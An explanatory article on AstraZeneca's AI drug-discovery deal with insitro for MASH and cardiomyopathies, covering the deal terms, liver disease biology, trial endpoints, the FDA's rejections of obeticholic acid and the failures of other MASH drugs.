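# Why AstraZeneca's AI deal with insitro targets MASH and heart muscle disease

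## The deal and the diseases it covers

On 15 October 2026, the British drugmaker AstraZeneca announced a research collaboration with insitro, a biotechnology company in South San Francisco that uses machine learning to look for the causes of disease. It covers metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH) and the cardiomyopathies. MASH is a liver disease in which fat, inflammation and cell injury lead to scarring over years or decades. The cardiomyopathies are diseases of the heart muscle. insitro will look for targets, meaning genes or proteins whose activity a drug could change. If the search produces drugs, AstraZeneca will take them into human trials.

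### Terms and division of work

AstraZeneca pays insitro $40 million upfront. Wingrove (2026), in *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro*, reported for Reuters that insitro could also earn up to about $1.46 billion in development and commercial milestones, plus royalties of a single-digit percentage of sales. Milestone payments fall due only when a project passes an agreed point, such as the start of a trial or a regulator's approval. The upfront payment is therefore the only sum insitro can count on, and it is about 2.7% of the $1.5 billion headline total. Royalties would come later still. On a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, a single-digit rate would bring insitro between $10 million and just under $100 million a year.

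Such a small upfront share is common in this industry. 智通财经's *阿斯利康(AZN.US)加入“AI+制药”热潮* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists another deal from the same week in which the Danish company Zealand Pharma promised Generate Biomedicines $30 million upfront and nearly $1.2 billion in milestones, making the upfront payment roughly 2.5% of the milestone total. According to the same report, about 175 AI-originated drug programmes have entered human trials since 2019, and none has yet led to an approved drug. Most drugs that enter trials fail, whoever discovered them, so few deals of this kind pay out in full. The $40 million is therefore a better guide to AstraZeneca's commitment than the $1.5 billion, and it is a modest sum for a company with annual sales above $50 billion.

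insitro uses its Virtual Human platform, which combines human data, genetics, lab-grown cells and machine learning, to work out what drives each disease. AstraZeneca chooses which targets to pursue, and insitro works on them until it has a development candidate, a molecule the company judges good enough for the safety studies that regulators require before a first human dose. AstraZeneca then runs and funds the clinical trials. It also receives exclusive worldwide rights to the programmes it selects, and the companies have given no date for bringing a medicine to market, according to *AstraZeneca заключила сделку на $1,5 млрд для разработки лекарств с помощью ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ.

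### The reasons the companies have given

AstraZeneca explained its choice of the two diseases by calling them "complex heterogeneous diseases where there is significant unmet need", in a statement quoted in pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026). Heterogeneous here means that patients with the same diagnosis can be ill for different biological reasons, so a drug that targets one of those reasons may help only some of them. According to Wingrove, AstraZeneca also said that both diseases had historically lacked effective therapies because researchers struggled to find their root drivers. But doctors in the United States can now prescribe two drugs for MASH, resmetirom and semaglutide, and newer drugs for some cardiomyopathies.

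Sharon Barr, who heads biopharmaceuticals research and development at AstraZeneca, talked mainly about competition. She told Wingrove that choosing new targets is among the hardest parts of research, and that a target already published in a major journal "is no longer novel", because every rival can read about it. A company that finds the link between a target and a disease early and tests it in cells gets ahead. This is a good reason to pay for target discovery, but it does not explain the choice of the liver and the heart muscle, because it would apply equally well to lupus or Parkinson's disease.

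Daphne Koller, insitro's founder and chief executive, partly explained the choice of MASH. In an interview reported by 智通财经, she said that insitro works on choosing drug targets, while most AI drug companies concentrate on later steps. She said insitro's MASH research was already well advanced and could yield targets fairly soon, but the cardiovascular work might take longer. insitro has its own MASH drug candidate, which inhibits the protein IRS1, so it already had models and data before AstraZeneca signed. Koller did not claim a similar head start in cardiomyopathy, which AstraZeneca presumably included for other reasons.

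The search is somewhat urgent for AstraZeneca because it dropped AZD2693, a gene silencer for MASH, after disappointing mid-stage results (Fierce Biotech, *AstraZeneca drops MASH drug over disappointing phase 2 data*). Neither company has publicly linked the insitro deal to that failure.

### From liver fat to cirrhosis

MASH is the form of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD) with inflammation and liver-cell injury. Doctors diagnose MASLD when more than 5% of a person's liver cells contain fat droplets (steatosis), the person has at least one metabolic risk factor, such as obesity, type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure, and they drink too little alcohol to explain the fat. Specialists changed both names in 2023, so older studies call MASLD "NAFLD" and MASH "NASH".

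The fat in the liver comes from several sources. To trace them, Kerry Donnelly and colleagues gave chemically labelled fats to a small group of patients with fatty livers and then analysed their liver tissue, in a study published in 2005. About 59% of the liver fat came from fatty acids circulating in the blood, 26% from fat the liver made out of sugar and other small molecules (de novo lipogenesis), and 15% directly from food. Insulin resistance increases the first two. Insulin normally stops fat tissue from releasing fatty acids after a meal. In a person with insulin resistance, the fat tissue keeps releasing them, and the body compensates by producing more insulin, which keeps the liver making fat.

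Stored fat does limited harm by itself. Liver cells convert surplus fatty acids into triglyceride, which is fairly inert, and burn some of the rest. When more fatty acids arrive than the cells can store and burn, partly processed fats build up and damage the cells' mitochondria and protein-making machinery. Injured cells swell, which pathologists call ballooning, and some die, releasing fragments of a structural protein, CK-18, that laboratories can measure in blood. Immune cells in the liver react to the debris and draw in others from the bloodstream. A pathologist diagnoses MASH when a biopsy shows fat, ballooning and inflammation together.

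The liver scars as it tries to repair itself. Stellate cells, which store vitamin A in a healthy liver, respond to injury signals by turning into cells that secrete collagen. Enzymes can clear the collagen, but a protein called TIMP-1 blocks them, and under constant injury scar tissue builds up faster than the body removes it. Scarring can reverse if the injury stops, so a drug that acts on the liver late in the disease might still help. Pathologists grade the scarring in five stages.

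| Stage | What the pathologist sees |
|---|---|
| F0 | No scarring |
| F1 | Scarring around the liver's smallest blood channels or around its portal tracts (where vessels and bile ducts enter), but not both |
| F2 | Scarring in both places |
| F3 | Bands of scar that bridge neighbouring regions |
| F4 | Cirrhosis: scar tissue surrounds nodules of regenerating liver cells |

Progress through these stages is slow and very uneven. In 2015, Siddharth Singh and colleagues pooled studies in which patients had two biopsies some years apart. They estimated that people who started without fibrosis advanced by one stage in an average of about 14 years if they had simple steatosis and about 7 years if they had steatohepatitis. Many patients never advance, and a minority go from little scarring to a great deal within a few years.

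Even at F4, the liver may still function adequately, a condition doctors call compensated cirrhosis. But scar tissue obstructs blood flow through the liver and raises the pressure in the vein that feeds it. When the liver can no longer function adequately, fluid collects in the abdomen, veins in the esophagus may bleed, and toxins the liver normally removes cause confusion. Cirrhosis also greatly raises the risk of liver cancer. *Pegozafermin Shows Cirrhosis Regression in Mice* (Abilov, 2026) reports that MASH has become a leading reason for liver transplants, and that no drug is approved for patients whose MASH has reached cirrhosis.

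When insitro presented data on its own candidate in June 2026, Koller said the field's main obstacle had been connecting early metabolic signs, such as de novo lipogenesis, with the scarring that determines how patients fare. Researchers know a good deal about how fat gets into the liver but much less about why only some fatty livers scar. A new target would be most valuable at the step from fat buildup to scarring.

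### How many people have MASH, and how many know it

Researchers estimate that about a third of adults have MASLD. In 2023, Zobair Younossi, a liver researcher now at Georgetown University, and colleagues calculated from studies published since 1990 that 30% of adults worldwide had MASLD and about 5% had MASH. In the most recent studies, the MASLD figure was 38%. Phuc Le and colleagues used a model to estimate in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 that 86 million US adults had MASLD in 2020 and 14.9 million had MASH. They projected that these numbers would reach 122 million and 23.2 million in 2050. When insitro announced agreements with Eli Lilly in 2024, it used a rounder figure of 100 million Americans with MASLD.

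Le and colleagues estimated 30,500 liver-related deaths among American adults with MASLD in 2020 and projected that the number would roughly triple to 95,300 in 2050, while MASH cases would rise by a little over half. Deaths grow faster than cases because scarring develops slowly, so people who developed the disease in early middle age during the obesity epidemic will reach cirrhosis in the coming decades. These projections depend on obesity rates and on how many people take the new weight-loss drugs, and both could change a lot before 2050.

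Most people with MASH do not know they have it. Early MASH seldom causes symptoms, and routine blood tests can look normal. Madrigal Pharmaceuticals, which sells resmetirom, estimated around the drug's 2024 launch that about 1.5 million Americans had been diagnosed with MASH. That is one in ten of the 14.9 million cases, but the fraction is rough because the two numbers come from different methods.

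Guidelines already provide a cheap way of narrowing the gap. The Fibrosis-4 index (FIB-4) uses a patient's age and three ordinary blood results:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) ÷ (platelet count × √ALT)

AST and ALT are enzymes that leak from injured liver cells and are measured in units per litre. The platelet count, measured in billions per litre, tends to fall as scarring advances. For a 60-year-old with an AST of 45, an ALT of 50 and a platelet count of 200, the index is (60 × 45) ÷ (200 × √50), or about 1.9. Naim Alkhouri, chief academic officer at Summit Clinical Research, told the *American Journal of Managed Care* that everyone with type 2 diabetes, metabolic syndrome or raised liver enzymes should have the calculation, and that doctors should investigate further if the result is above 1.3. In *Shared Decision-Making Shapes MASH Therapy Choices*, Alkhouri (2026) says primary care simply needs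 to follow the existing guidelines. In *MASH Drugs Raise Urgency for Earlier Diagnosis*, Loomba (2026) wants electronic health records to compute the index automatically, and argues that finding patients early has become more urgent now that doctors have drugs to prescribe.

The low diagnosis rate limits AstraZeneca's sales prospects. Of the 15 million patients in the potential market, a company can treat only those whom a doctor has tested and found to have significant scarring. That group is much smaller, though screening should enlarge it before any drug from the insitro work arrives.

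### Biopsy endpoints and accelerated approval

Drugs for a slow disease are hard to test, because a trial that waited for liver failure or death would need thousands of patients and many years. For serious conditions, US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit patients would feel. The company must then confirm that benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the later trial fails. Resmetirom and semaglutide both reached MASH patients by this route.

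For MASH without cirrhosis, the surrogate endpoint has been the result of a second biopsy, taken a year or more after the first. Under draft guidance the FDA issued in 2018, a patient counts as a success if steatohepatitis resolves and fibrosis gets no worse, or if fibrosis improves by at least one stage and steatohepatitis gets no worse. The FDA accepts either result, or both together, while the European Medicines Agency has asked for both.

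To decide whether MASH has resolved, pathologists score fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3 and ballooning from 0 to 2. MASH has resolved when ballooning is 0 and inflammation is 0 or 1, however much fat remains. For example, a patient might enter a trial with stage F3 scarring and scores of 2 for fat, 2 for inflammation and 1 for ballooning, and leave it with scores of 1, 1 and 0. The trial counts that patient as a success even if the scarring is still at stage F3.

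Researchers still disagree about whether that success means much for survival. Younossi has presented data in which fibrosis stage predicted death but MASH did not once he had accounted for fibrosis, and he argues in *MASH Fibrosis, Not Resolution, Predicts Mortality* (Joszt and Younossi, 2026) that trials should define success accordingly. The finding is a strong reason to care about scarring but a weaker reason to dismiss resolution. If inflammation and cell injury harm people mainly by causing scarring, an analysis that holds scarring fixed leaves out most of that harm, and MASH will seem harmless even though it causes the scarring. Resolving it could still prevent the next stage of fibrosis some years later. Only trials that follow treated patients to liver failure and death can settle the question.

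The dispute matters to a company choosing new targets because a drug that only lowers liver fat, or only calms inflammation, may win approval and still leave doctors unsure how it helps patients. A drug that acts directly on scarring has a stronger claim to help them, but it must show its effect within about a year of treatment, which is a short time for scarring to change.

Biopsy is also imprecise. The needle removes roughly one fifty-thousandth of the liver, and Fierce Biotech's *FDA considers noninvasive liver endpoint for clinical trials* pointed out that a sample can miss the disease because it is patchy. Pathologists looking at the same slide often disagree by a stage. These errors make some patients on placebo seem to improve, and they can hide a drug's real but moderate effect, causing it to fail. The procedure also hurts, occasionally causes serious bleeding, and puts people off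 joining trials. In 2025 the European agency and then the FDA qualified AIM-NASH, a machine-learning tool that helps pathologists score MASH biopsies in trials. It partly addresses the disagreement between pathologists, but not the risk that the needle misses the disease.

### Liver stiffness as a substitute

The leading alternative measures how stiff the liver is, since scar tissue is stiffer than healthy tissue. In vibration-controlled transient elastography (VCTE) a probe on the skin sends a small mechanical pulse through the liver, and ultrasound tracks how fast the wave travels. Stiffness follows from the speed:

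E = 3ρv²

Here E is stiffness, ρ is the density of the tissue (close to that of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre) and v is the speed of the wave. A wave moving at 2 metres per second gives a stiffness of 12 kilopascals, at which most liver specialists would suspect advanced fibrosis. Because stiffness depends on the square of the speed, a 30% fall in stiffness slows the wave by only about 16%.

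Many specialists now treat that 30% fall as meaningful, and clinics already rely on such tests. Alkhouri starts most patients on resmetirom without a biopsy and checks them after a year on a stable dose. He looks for a 30% drop in liver stiffness, a 30-unit drop in an ultrasound measure of liver fat and a 20% drop in liver enzymes. He estimates that 40% to 45% of patients in ordinary practice meet all three targets and about 45% respond partially. The remaining 10% or so have worse test results, and he switches them to the other drug. American insurers also now use non-invasive tests to approve and monitor treatment, according to Joszt and Younossi.

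The FDA has moved more slowly. On 27 August 2025 it accepted a letter of intent to qualify VCTE liver stiffness as a reasonably likely surrogate endpoint for adults with MASH and moderate-to-advanced fibrosis but no cirrhosis (FDA, 2025). Echosens, which makes the scanners, submitted the letter, and Eli Lilly, Boehringer Ingelheim and Novo Nordisk wrote in support. Acceptance is the first of three steps and commits the agency only to considering the evidence. In September 2024 Liver Forum, a group of companies, academics and regulators, had suggested that qualification would come around 2028 or 2029. In November 2026 Alkhouri was still saying that the FDA's openness to non-invasive endpoints could reshape future trials. Biopsy remains the established basis for accelerated approval in MASH.

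The agency has reason to be careful, because a test can sort patients by risk at the outset without showing whether a drug has changed their risk. *Noninvasive Liver Test Performs as Well as Biopsy in Predicting Liver Outcomes*, a release from the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD), describes a head-to-head comparison in which stiffness may have predicted serious liver events as well as biopsy did. But inflammation and congestion also stiffen the liver, so a drug that calmed inflammation could lower the reading without reducing the scarring. Using stiffness as a surrogate endpoint requires evidence that people whose stiffness falls on treatment later have fewer liver failures. The long trials of the first approved drugs are most likely to provide it.

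The timing may suit AstraZeneca. Going from a new target to a development candidate usually takes several years, and early human trials add more time. A target the company nominates in 2027 would probably not reach a large MASH trial before the 2030s, by which time a scan may have replaced the second biopsy. If so, trials would be cheaper and quicker to fill for AstraZeneca and its competitors.

### The cardiomyopathies

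A cardiomyopathy is a disease of the heart muscle that isn't explained by blocked arteries, faulty valves or high blood pressure. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, the muscle grows abnormally thick, often because of an inherited mutation affecting one of the proteins that make it contract. In a 1995 study, Barry Maron and colleagues examined 4,111 young American adults by ultrasound and found the disease in 7, which gives the usual estimate of 1 in 500. In dilated cardiomyopathy, the main pumping chamber stretches and weakens, from causes that include mutations, viral infections, alcohol and some cancer drugs. A survey of one Minnesota county in the 1980s found it in about 1 in 2,700 people, but Ray Hershberger and colleagues argued in 2013 that the true figure is closer to 1 in 250. Arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy, in which fat and scar tissue replace muscle and cause dangerous heart rhythms,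 affects somewhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 people. Restrictive cardiomyopathy, in which the walls stiffen and the heart cannot fill properly, is the rarest of the classic forms, and there is no firm estimate of how many people have it.

Transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy (ATTR-CM) also stiffens the heart, but by a different mechanism. The liver makes transthyretin, a protein that carries thyroid hormone and vitamin A. Sometimes the protein breaks apart, misfolds and forms deposits called amyloid in the heart, either because of an inherited mutation or, more often, with age alone. Common estimates of 300,000 to 500,000 patients worldwide are probably low, because doctors easily mistake the disease for ordinary heart failure. When Esther González-López and colleagues scanned 120 older patients in Spain who had heart failure with a normal pumping fraction and thickened heart walls,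 they found transthyretin amyloid in 16.

In the accounts by Wingrove and pharmaphorum, AstraZeneca named the cardiomyopathies only as a group, so the choice among these forms may still be open. The choice matters a great deal because hypertrophic disease often has a single known genetic cause, and drug companies have already acted on it. Dilated cardiomyopathy has dozens of causes and fits the company's phrase about heterogeneous disease much better.

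### How far the two halves overlap

The trade press and AstraZeneca both classed the deal as "cardiometabolic". Коммерсантъ links to AstraZeneca's press release, whose URL contains the words "difficult-to-treat cardiometabolic diseases". The label fits MASH well but most cardiomyopathies badly. For example, a teenager with an inherited mutation in a heart-muscle protein does not have a metabolic disease in the sense that someone with type 2 diabetes does.

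The word matches the way AstraZeneca organises its research, which treats cardiovascular, renal and metabolic disease as one field, shortened to CVRM. Scientific American's *A unified approach for protecting the body’s vital organs*, an article AstraZeneca paid for, argues that these conditions often occur in the same people and make one another worse, so one medicine may treat several. Its best example is that some drugs first used for type 2 diabetes are now standard for heart failure and chronic kidney disease. 智通财经 reports that Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, wants to expand in heart and metabolic disease and eventually combine some of the resulting drugs.

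The two diseases are also linked biologically, though some links are stronger than others. Cardiovascular disease kills more people with MASLD than liver disease does, but mostly through clogged arteries, which a cardiomyopathy drug would not treat. Obesity and diabetes can weaken or stiffen heart muscle directly. Scarring involves partly similar chemistry in the liver and the heart, so research on one organ could suggest drug targets in the other, although drugs against scarring have a poor record in both.

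The most direct link is transthyretin, a protein made by the liver that damages the heart. A gene silencer that acts in the liver can reduce the supply, and AstraZeneca had already tried to treat heart disease this way with eplontersen. Three months before the insitro deal, the drug failed its large trial in ATTR-CM (Fidler, 2026, *AstraZeneca, Ionis drug fails big heart disease study in major setback*).

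## Obeticholic acid: the MASH drug US regulators turned down

In a large trial, obeticholic acid, a pill from the American company Intercept Pharmaceuticals, reduced scarring in more patients than a placebo did. The FDA refused to approve it in 2020 and again in 2023, largely because of its side effects. This does not fit well with AstraZeneca's explanation for the shortage of MASH drugs, which is that researchers could not find what drives the disease.

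### How obeticholic acid works

The liver makes bile acids from cholesterol and sends them to the gut, where they help digest fat. Most return to the liver in the blood. At high concentrations they injure cells, so the body limits production through the farnesoid X receptor (FXR), a protein in liver and gut cells that turns genes up or down. When bile acids bind to FXR, they indirectly suppress the gene for CYP7A1, the enzyme that controls how fast cholesterol becomes bile acid.

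Obeticholic acid is a modified form of a human bile acid, chenodeoxycholic acid, and is about 100 times as potent at activating FXR. Besides lowering bile acid production, activating FXR influences how the liver handles fat and sugar. *Lessons on Drug Development*, a review of fatty liver trials, describes an animal study in which activating FXR protected the liver from fat, inflammation and fibrosis. Intercept Pharmaceuticals' *Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) adds that the drug made the scar-producing stellate cells less active and reversed cirrhosis in several animal models. If the same happened in people, the drug would reduce both the liver injury and the scarring that follows it.

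The first good evidence in patients came from FLINT, a phase 2 trial of 283 people run by the US National Institutes of Health. In the main analysis, 45% of patients on 25 mg a day improved by at least two points on an eight-point score of fat, inflammation and ballooning, with no increase in scarring, compared with 21% on placebo. The FDA named the drug a breakthrough therapy in January 2015, which gives a company closer help from the agency. FLINT's safety monitors had already raised concerns about LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries.

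### What REGENERATE found

Intercept started its phase 3 trial, REGENERATE, in December 2015. Younossi, Ratziu and colleagues reported the first results in *Obeticholic acid for the treatment of non-alcoholic steatohepatitis* (2019). By then, 332 centres in 20 countries had enrolled 1,968 patients. A third took 10 mg of the drug a day, a third took 25 mg and a third took a placebo. The main analysis covered the 931 patients with F2 or F3 fibrosis who had reached, or should have reached, their second biopsy at 18 months. The trial would succeed if the drug met either of the two standard biopsy endpoints.

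The 25 mg dose succeeded on fibrosis. Scarring improved by at least one stage, with no worsening of MASH, in 23% of patients on that dose and 12% on placebo. MASH resolved without worsening of fibrosis in 12% and 8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 10 mg dose failed on both endpoints. Fibrosis improved in 18% of patients on that dose, but the p-value of 0.045 missed the trial's threshold, which was stricter than usual because the trial tested two doses and two endpoints.

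Even the successful result was smaller than the planners had hoped. They expected about 37% of treated patients and 18% of placebo patients to improve, a gap of 19 percentage points, but the actual gap was 11. Missing data partly explain the low rates, because about one patient in five had no biopsy at 18 months and was counted as a failure.

The FDA also doubted the biopsy readings, since pathologists had often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier scores. Intercept therefore had panels of three new pathologists read the slides again. *Results from a new efficacy and safety analysis of the REGENERATE trial* (Sanyal, Ratziu and colleagues, 2023) reports the outcome, along with data from patients who had their biopsies later.

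| Reading | Patients (25 mg / placebo) | Fibrosis improved, MASH no worse (25 mg / placebo) | MASH resolved, fibrosis no worse (25 mg / placebo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathologist per patient | 308 / 311 | 23.1% / 11.9% | 11.7% / 8.0% |
| Panel of three, same patients | 308 / 311 | 22.4% / 9.6% | 6.5% / 3.5% |
| Panel of three, larger group | 539 / 536 | 21.0% / 12.3% | 7.2% / 3.5% |

The fibrosis result held up, though the gap in the larger group was only 8.6 points. The resolution rate was less stable. It roughly halved when different pathologists read the same slides, and roughly doubled, to 23% against 12% on placebo, when Younossi and colleagues reanalyzed it using the original pathologists' overall impression instead of the component scores. The panels also classified about one in eight patients as stage F4 at entry, although the trial had excluded people with cirrhosis.

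The side effects were easier to measure. By the end of 2021 REGENERATE had 2,477 patients, and 58% of those on 25 mg had reported itching, compared with 27% on placebo. Itching severe enough to disturb sleep or self-care affected 6.9% of patients on 25 mg and 0.4% on placebo. About one in eight patients on 25 mg stopped taking the drug because of itching.

In the first month, LDL cholesterol rose by an average of 24 mg/dL in patients taking 25 mg and fell by 3 mg/dL in those on placebo. It later came back down in the 25 mg group, at least partly because doctors prescribed statins. Of the patients not taking a statin at the start, 59% on the higher dose began one during the trial, compared with 32% on placebo.

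Liver injury was much rarer but worried the agency most. A committee of liver specialists, who did not know which patients were taking the drug, judged that the study tablets had at least possibly caused liver injury in 41 patients on 25 mg and 10 on placebo. The injury was moderate or worse in 8 of the 41 patients on 25 mg and 1 of the 10 on placebo.

Some of these harms follow from how the drug works. It makes the liver turn less cholesterol into bile acids, so more cholesterol stays in circulation. It also makes bile more saturated with cholesterol, which encourages gallstones. Among patients on 25 mg, 38 had their gallbladders removed, compared with 17 on placebo. Obeticholic acid is also less soluble in water than the body's own bile acids, and less soluble bile acids tend to be more toxic to liver cells.

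### Intercept's case and the FDA's

Intercept applied for accelerated approval in September 2019. The FDA extended its review by three months so that experts could examine the liver injuries, then rejected the application on 26 June 2020. It concluded that the risks outweighed a modest effect on a surrogate endpoint, and recommended that Intercept continue the trial until it had data on clinical outcomes. Intercept reapplied in December 2022 with the new biopsy readings and more than three times as much safety data. The new application did not include clinical outcomes because the trial was still collecting them.

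Intercept Pharmaceuticals had a reasonable argument. The FDA's guidance required only one biopsy endpoint, and the drug had met the one for fibrosis, the better predictor of death, on both readings. Patients had no approved drug in early 2023. Intercept also pointed to blood tests and liver stiffness, which had improved through four years of treatment. Stiffness fell even in patients whose biopsy stage had not changed, so the biopsies may have missed some of the benefit. The company proposed that only liver and digestive specialists supervise treatment.

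In a briefing document for its advisory committee, the FDA (2023) accepted that the drug reduced fibrosis, but there was dispute over how much that benefit was worth. Healio's *'Unfavorable benefit-risk'* (2023) reported the harms that Frank Anania, of the FDA's liver division, described for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. Compared with placebo, 263 more people would have itching (22 of them severely), 198 more would have abnormal blood lipids, 12 more would have gallbladder disease and 2 to 3 more would have moderate or worse liver injury. Based on the larger biopsy analysis, about 86 more of those 1,000 would have improved by one fibrosis stage after 18 months. Roughly three extra people would therefore have itching for each extra person with less scarring, and nobody knew how many of the 86 would live longer.

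Sanyal and colleagues, several of whom worked for Intercept, called the rates of liver events low and similar across the groups, while the FDA saw a serious signal. Both descriptions fit the data. The committee reviewed 199 possible liver injuries on 25 mg and 162 on placebo, which is not a large difference when MASH itself causes abnormal liver tests. But it thought the tablets were at least a possible cause of 65 of the injuries on 25 mg and only 12 of those on placebo. The FDA's comparison, of injuries the tablets may have caused, is the better one because the question was whether the drug injured livers, and the specialists judged the cause without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

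The agency had weaker evidence for its estimated rate of fatal injury. A 63-year-old man with F2 fibrosis developed jaundice about five months after starting the 25 mg dose and had a liver transplant on day 187. He had also had a bloodstream infection and had been taking diclofenac, a painkiller that can harm the liver. Intercept's outside committee considered obeticholic acid a possible cause, but FDA reviewers considered it at least a probable one, because the jaundice outlasted the infection and diclofenac usually causes a different pattern of injury. The reviewers counted the transplant as a death and calculated a rate of 1 in 827.

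The FDA normally starts to worry when a drug causes two cases of a certain severe liver injury in 3,000 patients. About 10% of such cases are fatal, so the threshold is equivalent to 0.2 deaths per 3,000. One transplant in 827 patients is 18 times that rate, but the multiple rests on one man. If the true rate were exactly at the threshold, a group of 827 would include at least one case this serious about 5% of the time. The FDA added that the rate would exceed even a threshold ten times as lenient, but at that level a group this size would include at least one case about 40% of the time. The 8 moderate or severe injuries against 1 are stronger evidence than the transplant alone.

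The FDA's most practical objection was that clinics would struggle to give the drug to the right people. Patients at F0 or F1 get worse too slowly to justify the risks. Patients at F4 had nothing to gain, since REVERSE, a separate trial in more than 900 people with compensated cirrhosis, had failed in 2022. The drug also builds up in the blood of people with cirrhosis. Intercept noted that treatment guidelines now recommend non-invasive tests, but the FDA answered that these tests cannot reliably separate F1 from F2 or F3 from F4, which would leave doctors dependent on biopsies. That could require many biopsies, since REGENERATE turned away 2,037 candidates on biopsy grounds, more than it enrolled.

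Patients would also need close monitoring for as long as they took the drug, which even the trial's doctors did not always provide. One woman's biopsy on day 470 showed that she was developing cirrhosis, but she kept taking obeticholic acid until day 551 and died nine days later. FDA reviewers disagreed about whether the drug was a probable or only a possible cause.

The advisory committee met on 19 May 2023 and voted 12 to 2, with two abstentions, that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. ConsultantLive reported that 15 of the 16 members then voted to defer approval until there was more clinical evidence. Close Concerns' *MASH Competitive Landscape* reports that the FDA rejected the drug for the second time in June and that Intercept stopped all its investment in MASH.

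Intercept ended REGENERATE that September. In the final results, presented in May 2024, fewer patients on 25 mg had progressed to cirrhosis on biopsy, but HCPLive reported only a trend towards better clinical outcomes. Because the trial stopped early, it had fewer deaths and liver failures to count, so the result neither confirms nor rules out a clinical benefit. In 2025 Intercept also withdrew the drug from the US market, ending its one approved use, in an autoimmune liver disease called primary biliary cholangitis. The confirmatory trial in that disease had failed to show an effect on death, transplantation and other liver events, according to BioSpace's *Intercept’s Ocaliva in Jeopardy as FDA Questions Efficacy, Safety Ahead of Adcomm*.

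### Why MASH drugs fail

A MASH drug can fail because its target matters too little to the disease, because the molecule is too weak or too toxic, or because biopsies are too noisy to reveal a real benefit. Obeticholic acid failed mainly because it was too toxic. Activating its target, FXR, reduced scarring somewhat, and both sets of pathologists saw the effect despite the noise. A better molecule might not have solved the problem, because part of the toxicity probably comes from activating FXR itself. Novartis's tropifexor, which activates FXR but isn't a bile acid, also caused itching and raised LDL cholesterol in phase 2. Novartis dropped it in 2021, the same year Enanta Pharmaceuticals gave up its own FXR drug.

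Selonsertib, from Gilead Sciences, is the clearest case of a drug with the wrong target. It blocks ASK1, an enzyme that becomes active in stressed cells and promotes inflammation, cell death and scarring. In 2020, Stephen Harrison and colleagues reported two phase 3 trials, STELLAR-3 in 802 patients with F3 fibrosis and STELLAR-4 in 877 with compensated cirrhosis. After 48 weeks, fibrosis had improved without worsening of MASH in 10% of STELLAR-3 patients on the higher dose, 12% on the lower dose and 13% on placebo. The STELLAR-4 figures were 14%, 13% and 13%. A protein that ASK1 activates became less active in patients' livers as the dose rose, which shows that the drug reached its target. Blood tests and other non-invasive measures of fibrosis did not improve either, so biopsy noise is unlikely to explain the lack of benefit.

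Elafibranor's failure in MASH is harder to explain. The drug, made by the French company Genfit, activates two receptors, PPAR-alpha and PPAR-delta, that help cells burn fat and restrain inflammation. Genfit's RESOLVE-IT trial assessed 1,070 patients after 72 weeks. MASH resolved without worsening of fibrosis in 19.2% of patients on the drug and 14.7% on placebo, and fibrosis improved in 24.5% on the drug and 22.4% on placebo. Noisy biopsies may have kept a modest benefit in MASH resolution from reaching statistical significance, but more likely the drug was too weak or did not activate enough of the PPAR family. Lanifibranor, which also activates a third member, PPAR-gamma, resolved MASH without worsening fibrosis in 49% of patients on its higher dose, compared with 22% on placebo, in a phase 2 trial of 247 people. Elafibranor does work against another liver disease, primary biliary cholangitis.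 The FDA approved it for that disease in 2024, when obeticholic acid was about to lose its approval for the same use.

Cenicriviroc blocks CCR2 and CCR5, receptors that immune cells use to find their way to an injured liver. It was meant to reduce inflammation, and so scarring, by letting fewer of these cells in. AbbVie stopped the phase 3 trial, AURORA, for lack of efficacy in early 2021, after 1,778 patients had enrolled. Quentin Anstee and colleagues later reported that, among the 1,293 patients in the first part, fibrosis improved without worsening of MASH after a year in 22.3% of those on the drug and 25.5% of those on placebo. A trial this large is unlikely to have missed a useful benefit because of noise. The drug probably had the wrong target, at least for a treatment used on its own. One possible reason is that some of the immune cells that enter the liver later help clear scar tissue,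 so keeping them out may do harm as well as good.

The placebo groups show how noisy the endpoint is. The share of placebo patients whose fibrosis improved by a stage ranged from about 10% in the second reading of REGENERATE to more than 25% in AURORA. The trials enrolled different patients and handled missing biopsies differently, but that much variation could easily hide a real drug effect of five percentage points. Noise does not explain why selonsertib and cenicriviroc did no better than placebo on any measure that mattered.

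### Were the drivers unknown?

AstraZeneca's claim fits selonsertib and cenicriviroc well. Both acted on steps that looked important in animals but did not control scarring in patients, as one would expect if researchers did not know what really drives the disease. The claim fits elafibranor only loosely, since the related drug did better. It does not fit obeticholic acid, because researchers had found a target that affects fibrosis but could not activate it safely enough.

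The claim also leaves out the simpler reason that companies went into phase 3 on thin evidence. Gilead's phase 2 trial of selonsertib had 72 patients and no placebo group. Elafibranor missed its main endpoint in phase 2, but Genfit went ahead after 19% of patients on the drug, against 12% on placebo, met a stricter definition of MASH resolution that was applied afterwards. Cenicriviroc missed its main endpoint too, but 20% of patients on the drug had less fibrosis after a year, against 10% on placebo, and the company pursued that result. A bigger phase 2 trial might have shown that any of the three didn't work, even without a better understanding of the disease.

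Better target discovery could still have helped, because none of the four targets had strong genetic evidence. If people born with a less active version of a gene develop less liver scarring, a company has some reason, before it pays for a trial, to expect that blocking the gene's protein will work. But AstraZeneca's AZD2693 had this kind of genetic support, and its phase 2 results were disappointing.

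## Resmetirom and semaglutide: the approved drugs for MASH

Resmetirom and semaglutide are both approved for MASH in the United States and the European Union. Resmetirom is a daily tablet that Madrigal sells as Rezdiffra, and the FDA approved it on 14 March 2024. Semaglutide is a weekly injection from the Danish company Novo Nordisk, which already sold it for type 2 diabetes and, as Wegovy, for obesity. The FDA added MASH to Wegovy's uses in August 2025. The EU approved resmetirom on 18 August 2025 (European Medicines Agency, *Rezdiffra (resmetirom)*, 2025) and semaglutide, under the new brand name Kayshild, on 26 March 2026 (European Medicines Agency, *Kayshild (semaglutide)*, 2026). *Two New Drugs Are Changing the Treatment of Fatty Liver Disease* (Rafoth, 2026), a physician's guide published on 22 October, lists no other approved MASH drugs.

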